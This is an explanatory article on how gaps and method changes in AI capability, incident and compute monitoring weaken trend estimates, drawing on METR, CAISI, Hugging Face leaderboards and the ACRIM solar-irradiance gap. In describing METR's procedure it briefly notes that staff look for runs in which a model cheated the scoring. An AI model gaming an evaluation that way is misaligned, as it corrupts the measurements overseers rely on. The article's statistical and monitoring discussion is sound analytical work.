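# What is lost when long-running AI risk monitoring is interrupted

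## AI risk monitoring and how it gets interrupted

AI risk monitoring is the repeated measurement of what artificial intelligence systems can do, what harm they cause and how much computing power is used to build them. Government institutes, nonprofit groups and a few companies do the measuring. Regulators, legislators and AI developers use the results to judge how dangerous the technology is becoming and how quickly.

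A monitoring program is an organised effort that repeats the same measurements over years and records the results. The results of one measurement, in chronological order, form a series. A gap is a period for which a series has no observations, or none that are public.

### What a series adds to a single test

One test on one day gives a level. Take the time horizon, a common measure of AI capability: the length of task, in skilled human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. If the best model this January has a time horizon of one hour, that is all anyone knows. If the best model next January has a time horizon of four hours, a rate follows. Call the two results H₁ and H₂ and their dates t₁ and t₂. Under steady exponential growth the doubling time, meaning how long a growing quantity takes to double, is

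d = (t₂ − t₁) / log₂(H₂ / H₁)

which in this case comes to twelve months divided by two doublings, or six months. Two results still leave open whether the pace changed along the way. For that an analyst needs at least a third, and in practice a good many more, because every result carries some error.

The record of computing power used to train AI models is long enough to show when its growth sped up. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, plotted it from 2010 to 2025. It grew tenfold about every five years before 2017, when researchers introduced the Transformer (the neural-network design behind today's chatbots), and about every 1.2 years after that. Its doubling time fell from about 18 months to a little over four. Someone who had examined only the models of 2020 could not have known how fast computing power was growing, or whether and when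 the rate had changed.

AI progress also seems to have sped up. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, used to estimate that time horizons doubled every seven months, roughly a threefold rise per year. A forum post on METR's 2026 update, *METR Time Horizons*, put the newer pace at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every three to four months. The post forecast that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, a training method, took up a sizable share of spending on computing power. Checking that forecast requires measurements from those years.

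Some changes in chatbot behavior last only days. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) describes AI Watchman, a project that asks chatbots the same questions on hundreds of social topics every week. In September 2025, while the Texas legislature was debating a bill to restrict abortion medication, OpenAI's model GPT-5 refused more questions about abortion than usual. A week later, the refusal rate had returned to its old level. Metaxa and Engler call these results preliminary and don't treat them as proof of a decision inside OpenAI. A one-off audit in August or October would have missed the increase.

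### Capabilities, incidents and computing power

Monitoring programs keep three kinds of record, and different people keep them on different money.

METR, a group funded by donations, keeps the best-known public record of AI capabilities. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it measures a model's time horizon, the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success. METR first pays skilled professionals to attempt its more than one hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The typical time of those who succeed becomes the task's length. Staff then work out which prompts, tools and effort get the model's best performance, a step called elicitation. They do this on a small separate set of tasks to avoid tuning the model to the real test. Next, they run the model six times on each task, about a thousand runs in all, and look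 for runs in which it cheated the scoring. Finally, they fit an S-shaped curve that relates task length to the chance of success and find where it crosses 50%. Measuring one model takes at least one to two weeks.

METR's main technical problem is saturation, which occurs when the best models complete nearly all of a test and it can no longer distinguish between them. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the task suite enlarged that January as nearly saturated, and since May METR has marked every result above 16 hours as unreliable. When a test is nearly saturated, small choices in the analysis can noticeably change the results. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that fixing one statistical mistake lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and those of older models by less.

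Governments also test models. The US does this through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a taxpayer-funded office of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Department of Commerce. The center began as the US AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as CAISI in June 2025, and NIST has recently changed the abbreviation to CAISSI. In 2026 the center evaluated models including DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, two Chinese open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. The UK AI Security Institute, a publicly funded part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, does similar work, and the two institutes have run joint tests.

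An AI model may behave differently once people use it than it did in testing. In 2025, CAISI asked practitioners how they monitor AI systems after release. NIST's *New Report* of March 2026 sorts the answers into six categories, from whether a system still works as intended to its large-scale effects on society. The report leaves some questions open, including how often to measure.

Records of harm from AI systems after their release come mostly from outside government. The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reports about real-world harm from AI, such as deepfake fraud. Sean McGregor started it in late 2018 with aviation's accident records in mind. The Responsible AI Collaborative, which asks readers for donations, now runs it. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies funded by its member governments, has its own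 monitor, which uses software to pick out AI incidents from news reports.

Both depend heavily on what becomes public. McGregor (2026) writes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that he had hoped companies and governments would add incidents of their own, but after eight years few have. He attributes this to legal liability. A company that records harm done by its product may be creating evidence for a future lawsuit. A government that gathers such data raises the liabilities of powerful firms, which is politically much harder than gathering reports of security flaws. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, had already observed that civil society groups with limited capacity were doing most of this work, and they wanted governments to take the lead. A record's reporting rate, the share of real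 incidents that end up in it, can rise or fall while the true number of incidents stays the same.

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that works on grants and commissioned projects, is the main source for the third kind of record. It keeps a database of AI models with their training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train each one. Its staff use the developer's published figure where there is one and otherwise estimate it, for instance from the number of chips and the length of the training run. Kearns drew his trend from this database.

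### Five kinds of interruption

Any of these records can break, and the break does not always look like a blank.

In the simplest kind of interruption, people stop running the test or entering the results, as happened at the results site Papers with Code in July 2025.

In a second case, measurement continues but the method changes. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, found in February 2025 that its Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models, had been rejecting correct mathematical answers because of their formatting. It rescored 3,751 submissions, with no change to the models themselves. The newsletter article *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings* reports that the average score on the mathematics test rose by 4.66 percentage points and that some models moved more than 200 places in the overall ranking. Hugging Face knew the size of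 the jump because it scored the same models both ways. When nobody does this, the series contains an unknown offset, meaning a jump of unmeasured size caused by a change of method.

Publication can stop while measurement continues. OpenAI published GPT-3's training compute in its 2020 paper but withheld the figure for GPT-4 in 2023, citing competition and safety, though it still had the number. A government office such as CAISI can likewise test a model and keep the result within the department, so outsiders can't tell whether a test took place.

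Coverage can also narrow, which is easy to overlook because new points keep appearing on the chart. In August 2026, METR had no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, three prominent models of that year. METR says it generally omits models because of limited capacity, and it warns that its list is not a complete record of the most capable models.

Finally, access to the models may end. Companies withdraw old models and alter current ones, sometimes without an announcement. A researcher might want to know what ChatGPT was telling voters about their eligibility in the week before an election. As Metaxa and Engler point out, nobody can recover those answers unless someone asked the question that week and saved them.

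Analysts can repair a broken series in a few ways. Linking means placing results from an old and a new test on one scale, using models or tasks common to both. Backfilling means adding observations for a past period, for instance by running an old open-weight model through a test it missed. Imputation replaces a missing value with an estimate, without adding a new observation.

### Two closures in 2025

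Hugging Face started the Open LLM Leaderboard in 2023, after its staff had tried to reproduce published test scores and found it nearly impossible. Developers often published no code, or tested their own model with a specially tuned set-up. The leaderboard gave every model the same questions in the same order, using spare capacity on the company's computing cluster. This first version lasted about a year and evaluated some 7,400 models, according to Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*. By then the best models had reached the human baseline on three of the tests, some newer models appeared to have been trained on test questions, and a few tests contained errors.

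So in June 2024 the company replaced all the tests with six harder ones. It also rescaled the scores so that random guessing earned zero points, which turned a raw score of 50 on a test with two possible answers into a 0. The leaderboard kept its name, but scores from before and after the change are not on the same scale.

The second version ran until 13 March 2025 and covered 4,576 models, from under one billion to more than 140 billion parameters. According to Kearns, its creators said it had become obsolete because its six tests did not assess reasoning or the ability to act as an agent, the areas where models were improving. On the Hugging Face site, the user burtenshaw welcomed the closure because many community leaderboards would now share work that one company had done. A reply objected that the replacements included only the big providers' models, and that independent developers had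 lost the only place where they could compare their work with everyone else's. The objection has some force because the new leaderboards, with their different entrants and rules, do not continue the old series, although together they may cover more abilities.

The data survived in good condition. Hugging Face still offers the second version's results on its *OpenEvals* page and about 7,000 datasets from the first in its *Open LLM Leaderboard Archive*. After the closure, Kearns went back to the raw files for one of the six tests, for which the leaderboard had shown only an overall score, and rebuilt separate scores on 19 kinds of task for 4,395 models. He had to drop only 181 models with incomplete results. To analyse the scores, he adapted a formula from item response theory, a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of tasks and the ability of test-takers together.

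Papers with Code had a wider scope and a messier end. From 2018 it linked machine learning papers to their code and test results, and ranked the results for each task. Anyone could submit results. Facebook, now Meta, took it over in December 2019 and promised that it would stay a "neutral, open and free resource", as quoted in *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (López-Moreno, Kim and Dolores-Cuenca, 2026). Coursera's *Papers with Code* dates the closure to 24 July 2025. López-Moreno and colleagues conclude that upkeep no longer matched the host's priorities. This is a plausible inference, but they write from outside Meta.

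They also count historical benchmark tables and links to independent code among the things that are not fully recoverable, although Hugging Face's *paperswithcode Archive* holds a saved copy with about 576,000 papers, 300,000 links between papers and code, and 2,250 entries of evaluation tables. Researchers use it. *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics* (2026), for example, took its collections of papers from a copy dated 29 July 2025. But the copy is static, so it contains nothing newer, and the volunteers who used to add other people's results lost the place where they did so.

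Hugging Face offered to continue the work, at first under narrower rules. López-Moreno and colleagues note that Papers with Code had accepted results from any platform, whereas Hugging Face required a model to be publicly available on the Hugging Face site and compatible with the company's testing software. This excluded every model whose developer keeps its parameters private, including most of the strongest models. Papers with Code reopened at a new address in the spring of 2026, initially with only high-impact papers. Hugging Face's *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features* (2026) announced that the site would also accept papers and blog posts from outside the usual preprint server.

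## How a gap weakens the estimate of a trend

The closures of 2025 ended whole series, but more often a series resumes after a break, and analysts have to estimate the growth rate from the remaining results. They usually take the base-2 logarithm of each result and fit a straight line by least squares. One unit on that scale is one doubling, so the slope of the line is the number of doublings per month, and one divided by the slope is the doubling time in months.

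### The error of a slope

The points never lie exactly on the line. Call their typical distance from it s, the scatter, measured in doublings. For N results spaced evenly over T months, the standard error of the slope, meaning the typical distance between the estimated slope and the true one, is

SE = s × √(12 / (N × T²))

The formula comes from the standard error of a fitted slope, which is s divided by the square root of a sum. The sum adds up the squared distance in time of each result from the middle of the record. Evenly spaced dates have an average squared distance of T²/12, so the sum is N × T²/12. Leverage here means this sum. A result from the first or last month adds a lot to it, while one from the middle adds almost nothing.

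Suppose a program publishes one result a month for two years, so N = 24 and T = 24. Suppose also that the scatter is half a doubling and the true doubling time is four months, which makes the true slope 0.25 doublings per month. The standard error is then 0.5 × √(12 / (24 × 576)), or about 0.0147. About 95% of estimates fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true slope, between 0.221 and 0.279 doublings per month, which corresponds to doubling times of 3.6 to 4.5 months.

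The example assumes that growth is steadily exponential, that the scatter stays the same throughout, and that the error in one result is unrelated to the error in the next. Its numbers are realistic for 2025. METR added more than twenty models to its time-horizon page between March 2025 and May 2026, and its 95% intervals often extend a factor of two, or one doubling, in either direction. This corresponds to a scatter of about 0.5 doublings.

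Newer results are noisier. Ajeya Cotra of METR reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 was estimated at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That corresponds to a scatter (s) of roughly 0.9. Since the standard error is proportional to s, a record of such results would have margins almost twice as wide.

### Missing results and changed methods

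Suppose the middle third of the example, the eight results from months 9 to 16, is missing and the method stays the same. A block a third as long as the full record has a third as many results, and their squared distances from the block's own middle are on average a ninth as large. Leverage therefore shrinks with the cube of length, and the middle third holds only 1/27 of the total. Losing it raises the standard error by a factor of √(27/26), or about 2%, so the eight-month gap barely affects the precision of the estimated average growth rate over the two years.

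If all 24 results are restored but the method changes after month 12, and nobody has measured how much the change shifts the results, the analyst can no longer estimate growth from the difference in level between the two halves. Any part of that difference could come from the new method. The analyst can use only the slope within each half, and so fits two parallel lines with one shared slope and separate levels. Each half has (1/2)³, or 1/8, of the original leverage, so together they keep a quarter of it, and the standard error of the slope doubles.

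If the program loses the middle third of its record and returns with a different method, only the slopes within the two outer thirds are usable. Each third has 1/27 of the full record's leverage, so the standard error of the trend grows by a factor of √(27/2), or about 3.7.

| Record | Leverage kept | Standard error | 95% range for the doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, one method | all | ×1 | 3.6 to 4.5 months |
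| Middle third missing, same method | 26/27 | ×1.02 | 3.6 to 4.5 months |
| Complete, unknown offset at the midpoint | 1/4 | ×2 | 3.2 to 5.2 months |
| Middle third missing, unknown offset | 2/27 | ×3.7 | 2.8 to 6.9 months |

The last range, a doubling time of 2.8 to 6.9 months, means that the measured capability could be growing anywhere from about twentyfold a year down to a little over threefold. With the complete record, the same analyst would have estimated six- to tenfold growth.

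A program can slowly recover the lost precision by running longer. With monthly results, a program that changed its method after month 12 needs about 23 months on the new method to match the leverage of an unbroken two-year record, which it does in month 35. If the program also had a gap, it takes until about month 40.

A change of method can distort a trend even if every method has large errors, because errors drop out of the slope only when they affect every result in the same way. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data, treating the human completion time of each task as uncertain instead of exactly known. A systematic error in those times as large as the differences between individual people would move the time horizons by a factor of 2.3, up or down. The doubling time, which depends on the slope, changed by less than 10% in every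 version of the analysis. ErnestScribbler notes that the slope could be biased if METR recruited stronger professionals for the harder tasks, but had no data to test this.

That protection lasts only while every model faces the same tasks with the same timings. When a program resumes after a gap with new tasks, timed by new people, its estimates have a new systematic error that doesn't cancel with the old one. If the two errors differ by a factor of 2.3, the series jumps by 1.2 doublings, equal to nearly five months of growth in the example.

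### The general result for level shifts

Environmental scientists faced this problem decades ago, when stations replaced or moved instruments. In *Factors affecting the detection of trends*, Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues (1998) worked out how such changes affect trend estimates from monthly records of quantities such as ozone and ultraviolet radiation. They assumed a linear trend plus one permanent jump of unknown size at a known date.

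If a fraction τ of the record comes before the jump, the standard error of the trend grows by

1 / √(1 − 3τ(1 − τ))

The cube rule gives the same expression, since the two pieces keep τ³ + (1 − τ)³ = 1 − 3τ(1 − τ) of the leverage. The factor is 2 for a jump at the midpoint, about 1.5 for a jump a quarter or three quarters of the way through, and close to 1 for a jump near either end.

Weatherhead and colleagues also allowed for correlated errors, since in many records a high month tends to follow a high month. If the correlation between neighbouring errors is φ, the standard error grows by a further factor of about √((1 + φ)/(1 − φ)), because correlated errors produce runs of high or low values that look like a trend. At φ = 0.5 the factor is 1.73, which alone would widen the full-record range in the AI example to between 3.3 and 5.0 months. Errors in AI results are probably correlated to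 some extent because developers build each model on the last one, but the size of the correlation is uncertain.

They then turned the standard error into waiting time. They counted a trend as real when the estimate exceeded two standard errors, and asked how many years of data would give a 90% chance of reaching that point. With noise σ and a trend of size ω per year, the answer is roughly

n = (3.3 × σ/ω × √((1 + φ)/(1 − φ)))^(2/3)

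and a jump at the midpoint multiplies it by 1.59. For typical ultraviolet readings in the United States and a trend of 1% a year, an unbroken record needs 11.9 years. One with a jump at the quarter point needs 15.7 years, and one with a jump in the middle 18.9.

These results assume that the analyst knows about the jump and allows for it. If the analyst ignores a jump of size δ and the errors are independent, the estimated trend is wrong by about 6τ(1 − τ)δ/n per year. In one example from Weatherhead and colleagues, ultraviolet readings at Albuquerque from 1978 to 1990 appeared to fall by 0.85% a year, four times the standard error. When they allowed for a jump of about −9% in September 1986, they found no detectable trend (+0.1% a year, with a standard error of 0.3). They considered a jump at the site highly probable, although they did not know the cause of every jump in their examples.

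In the two-year AI example, if an unnoticed change at the midpoint doubled every later result, a true doubling time of 4 months would appear to be 3.2 months. If the change halved later results, the doubling time would appear to be 5.3 months. Both figures lie outside the range of 3.6 to 4.5 months that the analyst would report. The analyst would also see no sign of the error in a short, noisy series, where a jump of one doubling is only twice the ordinary scatter.

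Knowing the approximate size of the jump makes the trend estimate much more precise. For a ten-year record with φ = 0.5 and a jump in the middle, Weatherhead and colleagues found that the trend's standard error is 1.8 times that of an unbroken record if the size of the jump is unknown. The factor falls to 1.2 if a side-by-side comparison, or another way of joining the two records, estimates the size to within a third of the random monthly noise.

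A change of method can shift some models' results more than others. METR's statistical correction of March 2026 did this, so it changed the slope of the trend as well as its level. METR could recompute the whole series because it had kept the result of every run. If it had lost the old runs, no single offset would have lined up the uncorrected results with the corrected ones.

### A change of pace inside the gap

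The reassuring 2% in the table holds only if growth was steady throughout, because fitting a straight line through the points on either side of a gap means assuming that the growth rate didn't change during the gap.

During a twelve-month gap in monitoring, a capability that doubles every 3.6 months grows about tenfold, and one that doubles every 7 months grows 3.3-fold. An analyst who knows only the last result before the gap therefore has a threefold range for the present level. When measurement resumes with the same method, the analyst learns the total growth but not its timing. If the growth was tenfold, the doubling time may have been 3.6 months all year, or it may have been 7 months in the first half of the year and 2.4 months in the second. Both histories fit the same observations but lead to very different forecasts.

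Suppose the analyst in this example wants to know whether the doubling time fell from 7 months in the first year to 4 months in the second, a change in slope of 0.107 doublings per month. With all 24 results, the 95% margin on a change at the midpoint is ±0.115, slightly too wide to distinguish a change of this size from zero. With the middle third missing, the analyst has to compare two eight-month pieces, and the margin widens to ±0.21. The gap increases the error of the change in slope by 84%, compared with 2% for the average slope.

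Detecting a change in a trend takes a lot of data even without a gap. When Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025), with others at METR, first published the estimate of a seven-month doubling time, they added only that growth might have sped up in 2024. They had good reason to be cautious, because if the true doubling time were 4 months, six results spread over one year with a scatter of 0.5 would give a range of 2.7 to 7.4 months, which includes the old seven-month rate.

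Progress seems to have changed pace again since then. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Anyone whose series had stopped in October 2025 would have carried the old rate forward, though even a complete series leaves the size of the speed-up uncertain. Outsiders can check only part of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

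A gap and an unknown offset together are worse, because they make a burst of progress indistinguishable from a change of method. Suppose a series doubles every 7 months both before and after a one-year gap. At that rate it should rise 3.3-fold during the gap, but it rises tenfold. Progress may have sped up for a while, or the new test may give scores three times as high. It is impossible to tell which from the series alone, however many results the program adds later.

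The straight line itself is also in some doubt. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If a gap had hidden the period when the best models crossed this flat range, the jump in time horizon afterwards would have looked like faster progress. Nguyen and Fithian were able to find the flat range because they had intermediate results for each task. They don't dispute the exponential growth in the plot, which is an empirical pattern and not part of METR's statistical model.

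### Gaps that coincide with unusual events

Missing results often differ from those of other months, contrary to what this section has assumed so far. If the cause of a gap is related to the quantity being measured, the remaining results are a skewed sample, and the estimate is biased as well as imprecise.

In the two-year example, the program might lose the four results above the line in the last eight months because the strongest models have exhausted its test. The four remaining results from that period would lie on average 0.4 doublings too low. The fitted slope would fall from 0.25 to about 0.23, and the doubling time would come out at 4.3 months. This bias is small next to the margins in the table, but collecting more results under the same conditions shrinks the margins without reducing the bias, so the analyst grows more confident in a wrong figure. The remaining points also lie closer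 together than a full set would, so the computed standard error doesn't reveal the bias.

According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR's time-horizon plot ended with Claude Mythos in May 2026. METR added that result on the same day as its 16-hour warning, so the new points stopped when the tasks became too easy. Limited capacity may also have contributed, and METR says it tends to prioritize evaluations that help assess the risks of AI acting autonomously. Either way, the missing months aren't a random sample of the series, because fast progress made the tasks too easy.

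In November, METR published its next round of evaluations of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), and reported that measuring these capabilities is also becoming more difficult. For time horizons, the rapid improvement and the growing difficulty of measuring them have a common cause.

The direction of the bias depends on what caused the gap. A program that skips weak models because nobody cares about them will overstate typical progress, though it may still track the strongest models well. One that loses access to the strongest models will understate frontier capabilities. An analyst who knows why results are missing can at least tell whether the estimate is too high or too low, and recording the reason at the time takes little effort.

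### The ACRIM gap

Solar physicists have faced this problem for more than three decades. Since 1978, satellites have measured total solar irradiance, the power of the sunlight that reaches the top of Earth's atmosphere, which is about 1,361 watts per square metre. It rises and falls by about 0.1% with the eleven-year cycle of solar activity. Climate researchers want to know whether there is also a slower trend, since a brightening Sun would contribute to global warming.

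The best early instruments were two monitors called ACRIM, short for Active Cavity Radiometer Irradiance Monitor. The first operated from 1980 until July 1989. The second was meant to launch while the first still worked, so that both would measure the Sun at the same time. The 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster prevented this, and ACRIM2 did not start measuring until October 1991.

Each monitor tracked changes in sunlight precisely, because checking its sensors against spare ones allowed correction for wear to within 50 parts per million, or 0.005%. But Willson and Mordvinov (2003) report, in *Secular total solar irradiance trend during solar cycles 21–23*, that measurements of the absolute level differed by 0.1 to 0.3% between instruments of the period. Without an overlap, the difference in level between ACRIM1 and ACRIM2 was therefore an unknown offset several times larger than the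 trend being estimated, which is about 0.04% per decade.

Two weaker instruments operated throughout the gap and overlapped with both monitors. One, on the Nimbus 7 satellite, took measurements almost 200 times as often as the other, on the Earth Radiation Budget Satellite (ERBS), which observed the Sun only about once every two weeks. Neither had a way to measure its own wear. During the gap, the Nimbus 7 readings rose and the ERBS readings fell.

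The ACRIM team, led by Richard Willson, used Nimbus 7 data to join the two monitors' records and found that the Sun had brightened by 0.05% per decade between the quiet periods of 1986 and 1996. A later version of their composite lowered this to 0.037%. Claus Fröhlich and Judith Lean built a rival composite, PMOD, in which they adjusted the Nimbus 7 data to agree with ERBS, and found almost no trend. *ACRIM-gap and total solar irradiance revisited* (Krivova, Solanki and Wenzler, 2009) reports an increase of about 0.5 watts per square metre in the ACRIM composite and a difference of less than 0.06 in PMOD.

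Each side had a physical reason to distrust the data the other used to bridge the gap. In September 1989 the Nimbus 7 instrument was off for several days after its output saturated. When it returned to normal, its readings were about 0.4 watts per square metre higher, and there are signs of a second rise of similar size. Krivova and colleagues trace the disagreement to this change, which PMOD corrects for and the ACRIM composite does not. Willson and Mordvinov answered that the ERBS sensor had been wearing out. Solar activity was climbing to its maximum during the gap, so they expected the Sun to brighten, as in the Nimbus 7 data, and the falling ERBS readings looked wrong to them. They also objected that the PMOD team had altered published measurements in ways that brought them closer to models of the Sun. The gap coincided with unusual events, and a worn or disturbed sensor is hardest to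 recognise when what it measures is also changing fast.

Replacing both instruments with a model also gave conflicting results. In 2009, Nicola Scafetta and Willson bridged the gap with a model that calculates the Sun's brightness from its magnetic activity, and found an increase of 0.45 watts per square metre. Their version of the model relied on sunspot numbers and was designed for changes over decades and centuries. Krivova and colleagues used a version based on almost daily maps of the Sun's magnetic field, which was more accurate over months, the timescale that mattered here. They found a decrease of between 0.15 and 0.7 watts per square metre, depending on the model's one adjustable setting and on the period used to match it to the monitors. They warned against using the result in place of measurements, since the model can't be used to detect changes in brightness unrelated to magnetism.

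*Total solar irradiance satellite composites and their phenomenological effect on climate* (2009) compares three ways of treating the gap in the satellite record. Two of them put the 1996 solar minimum above that of 1986, by 0.67 and 0.28 watts per square metre, and the third put it 0.11 below. Each figure had an error of ±0.1, but the choice of treatment changed the result by almost 0.8. The combined estimate was 0.28 ± 0.4, a range that includes zero.

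The argument began when Willson claimed a trend in 1997 and the first PMOD composite appeared a year later. In 2014, 23 years after the gap had closed, *ACRIM total solar irradiance satellite composite validation versus TSI proxy models* still defended the upward trend and called continuity across the gap the greatest challenge in extending the record back before 1991. The later *Comparison of decadal trends among total solar irradiance composites* also defended the trend, and attributed the whole difference between the ACRIM and PMOD composites to the choice of data used to bridge the gap.

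The evidence now favours little or no change. *A Bayesian model for inferring total solar irradiance from proxies* jointly estimated the satellites' noise and drift and the link between the Sun's brightness and other signs of solar activity. It put the change across the gap at 0.01 watts per square metre, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.09, which agrees with PMOD and excludes the ACRIM figure. The trend can still be defended, because the estimate relies on those other signs of activity, and Willson and Mordvinov had argued that the Sun's brightness may also change for reasons unconnected with its magnetic cycle. Direct measurements from both monitors in the same months would have tested that possibility, but none exist.

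## Joining the records before and after a gap

AI evaluators can often still run last year's models if someone has kept them available. A program that returns from a gap with a new test can therefore run it on models that were scored on the old test and compare the results. This comparison, the simplest form of linking, lets analysts estimate the offset between the two tests and state the error in that estimate.

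### Linking through shared models

Suppose a program that measured time horizons ran out of money and resumed eight months later with new tasks and new measurements of how long people take to do them. Three models from before the gap are still available, so the staff run them on the new test with the same prompts and tools as before.

| Model | Old test | New test | Ratio | Difference in doublings |
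|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 hour | 1.5 hours | 1.5 | 0.58 |
| B | 2 hours | 2.4 hours | 1.2 | 0.26 |
| C | 4 hours | 8 hours | 2.0 | 1.00 |

The models are the same as before, so any difference comes from the tests or from measurement error. The average difference is 0.62 doublings, so the new test gives time horizons about 1.53 times as long as the old one. Dividing a later result by 1.53 puts it on the old scale, so a time horizon of 12 hours on the new test becomes 7.8 hours.

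The offset is also uncertain. The three differences have a standard deviation of 0.37 doublings, so the standard error of their average is 0.37/√3, or 0.21. Three values give only a rough estimate of the spread, so the 95% interval extends 4.3 standard errors either way instead of the usual 1.96, from −0.3 to 1.5 doublings. The new test's results might be anywhere from a fifth too low to nearly three times too high.

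The link's error hardly matters for any single new model. If the model's own result has an error of half a doubling, adding the link's error gives √(0.5² + 0.21²), or 0.54 doublings. The link's error matters more for the trend, because it is the same in every converted result. If the true factor is 1.8, every converted result is 17% too high, and more results won't average that out. An analyst who converts the new results and then fits a line as if they had all come from the old test will report error margins that are too narrow. The fit should include the offset as an extra unknown, held near 0.62 with a standard error of 0.21.

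The next table does this for the two-year example from the previous section, with the middle third missing and a new test used after the gap. The calculation assumes that the spread of 0.37 is known and that the link's error is unrelated to the errors in the record.

| Shared models | Standard error of the offset | Standard error of the trend | 95% range for the doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | no estimate | ×3.7 | 2.8 to 6.9 months |
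| One | 0.37 | ×1.7 | 3.3 to 5.0 months |
| Three | 0.21 | ×1.3 | 3.5 to 4.7 months |
| Ten | 0.12 | ×1.1 | 3.5 to 4.6 months |

Three shared models recover most of what the interruption cost. The unbroken record gave 3.6 to 4.5 months.

The row for one model is too optimistic, because the analyst can't calculate a spread from a single difference and has to guess one. If B had been the only model left, the estimated factor would have been 1.2, and if C had, 2.0. The analyst could not have told from either result which was closer to the truth. If the old and new results each have an independent error of half a doubling, the difference between them has an error of 0.7 doublings, and the trend's standard error grows by a factor of 2.4 instead of 1.7.

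If no model took both the old and new tests, the analyst can compare success rates on any tasks the two tests share. A third test may also help if someone else gave it to models from both periods, though each step in such a chain adds error. Otherwise, the program has two separate series, each with a growth rate for its own period, and neither covers the months in between. Sliding the new series up or down until it continues the old trend assumes that the pace did not change during the gap.

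### Item response theory

Comparing averages works for two tests. Most programs end up with a dozen or more, each taken by a different set of models, and for these analysts use item response theory. Educational testers developed it to compare students who had sat different exams. In its simplest form, the chance that model i succeeds at task j is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

where θᵢ is the model's ability and δⱼ is the task's difficulty, both on the same scale. When they are equal, the chance is 50%. The odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, are e^(θᵢ − δⱼ), so a fixed step in ability multiplies the odds on every task by the same amount.

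Suppose model X took only the old test and solved 80% of it, while model Y took only the new test and solved 50%. Model Z took both, solving 50% of the old test and 20% of the new one. For simplicity, assume the tasks within each test are equally difficult. Z's odds of solving a task were 1 on the old test and 0.25 on the new one, so the new tasks are harder by ln 4, or 1.39 units. X's odds on the old test were 4 and Y's odds on the new test were 1. Each is four times Z's odds on the same test, which puts both models 1.39 units above Z. X and Y are therefore equally able, although they never attempted the same task and their raw scores are 30 points apart.

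In practice a computer estimates all the abilities and difficulties together, choosing the values that make the recorded successes and failures most probable. Nobody has to pick the linking models, since any model that attempted tasks from both tests serves as a link. But the tests must have at least some models or tasks in common. Otherwise, an analyst could add 5 to every ability and difficulty on one side without changing any predicted success. Bayesian versions of the method, which start from an assumed range of plausible values, will still produce a ranking in that case, but the comparison between the two groups comes from that assumption.

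### CAISI's and Epoch AI's scales

CAISI, a government office, used the method in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). To compare GLM-5.2, which was released in June 2026, with earlier models, CAISI fitted the formula above to the results of 35 models on 15 tests. It set the scale so that a gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. Such a gain would raise a model's chance of success on a task from 10% to 53%, or from 50% to 91%.

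CAISI reports only nine of the 15 tests for new models. The other six, such as Humanity's Last Exam and the cybersecurity test Cybench, are in the fit as "historical benchmarks". Keeping them has no downside, and dropping them would remove the link between older models and the newer tests.

DeepSeek V4 Pro had attempted only some of the tasks in CTF-Archive-Diamond, a hacking benchmark. CAISI used those to estimate a score of 32% for the whole set and marked it as imputed. This is a sensible way to fill a cell in a table, but the estimate contains no information beyond the tasks the model attempted. It also has no error margin, while GLM-5.2's score on the same benchmark is 39.3 ± 2.9. Someone who copies the table without the footnote will take the estimate for a measurement. CAISI left DeepSeek's cell empty for another hacking benchmark, ExploitBench.

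Saturation affects this scale too. On the three mathematics tests, all five models in CAISI's table scored between 95% and 100%. Under the formula, going from 97% to 99% triples the odds and adds about 190 points, but on a 30-problem test that difference is less than one problem. The harder tests therefore have to separate the strongest models.

CAISI also fitted cybersecurity separately. Overall, GLM-5.2 was about level with GPT-5.2, from December 2025, but in cybersecurity it was about level with Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two months later. The formula assumes that one number describes a model, and a single number would have hidden this difference. So when linking tests, a shared model that is unusually strong in the new test's subject makes the new test look easier than it is.

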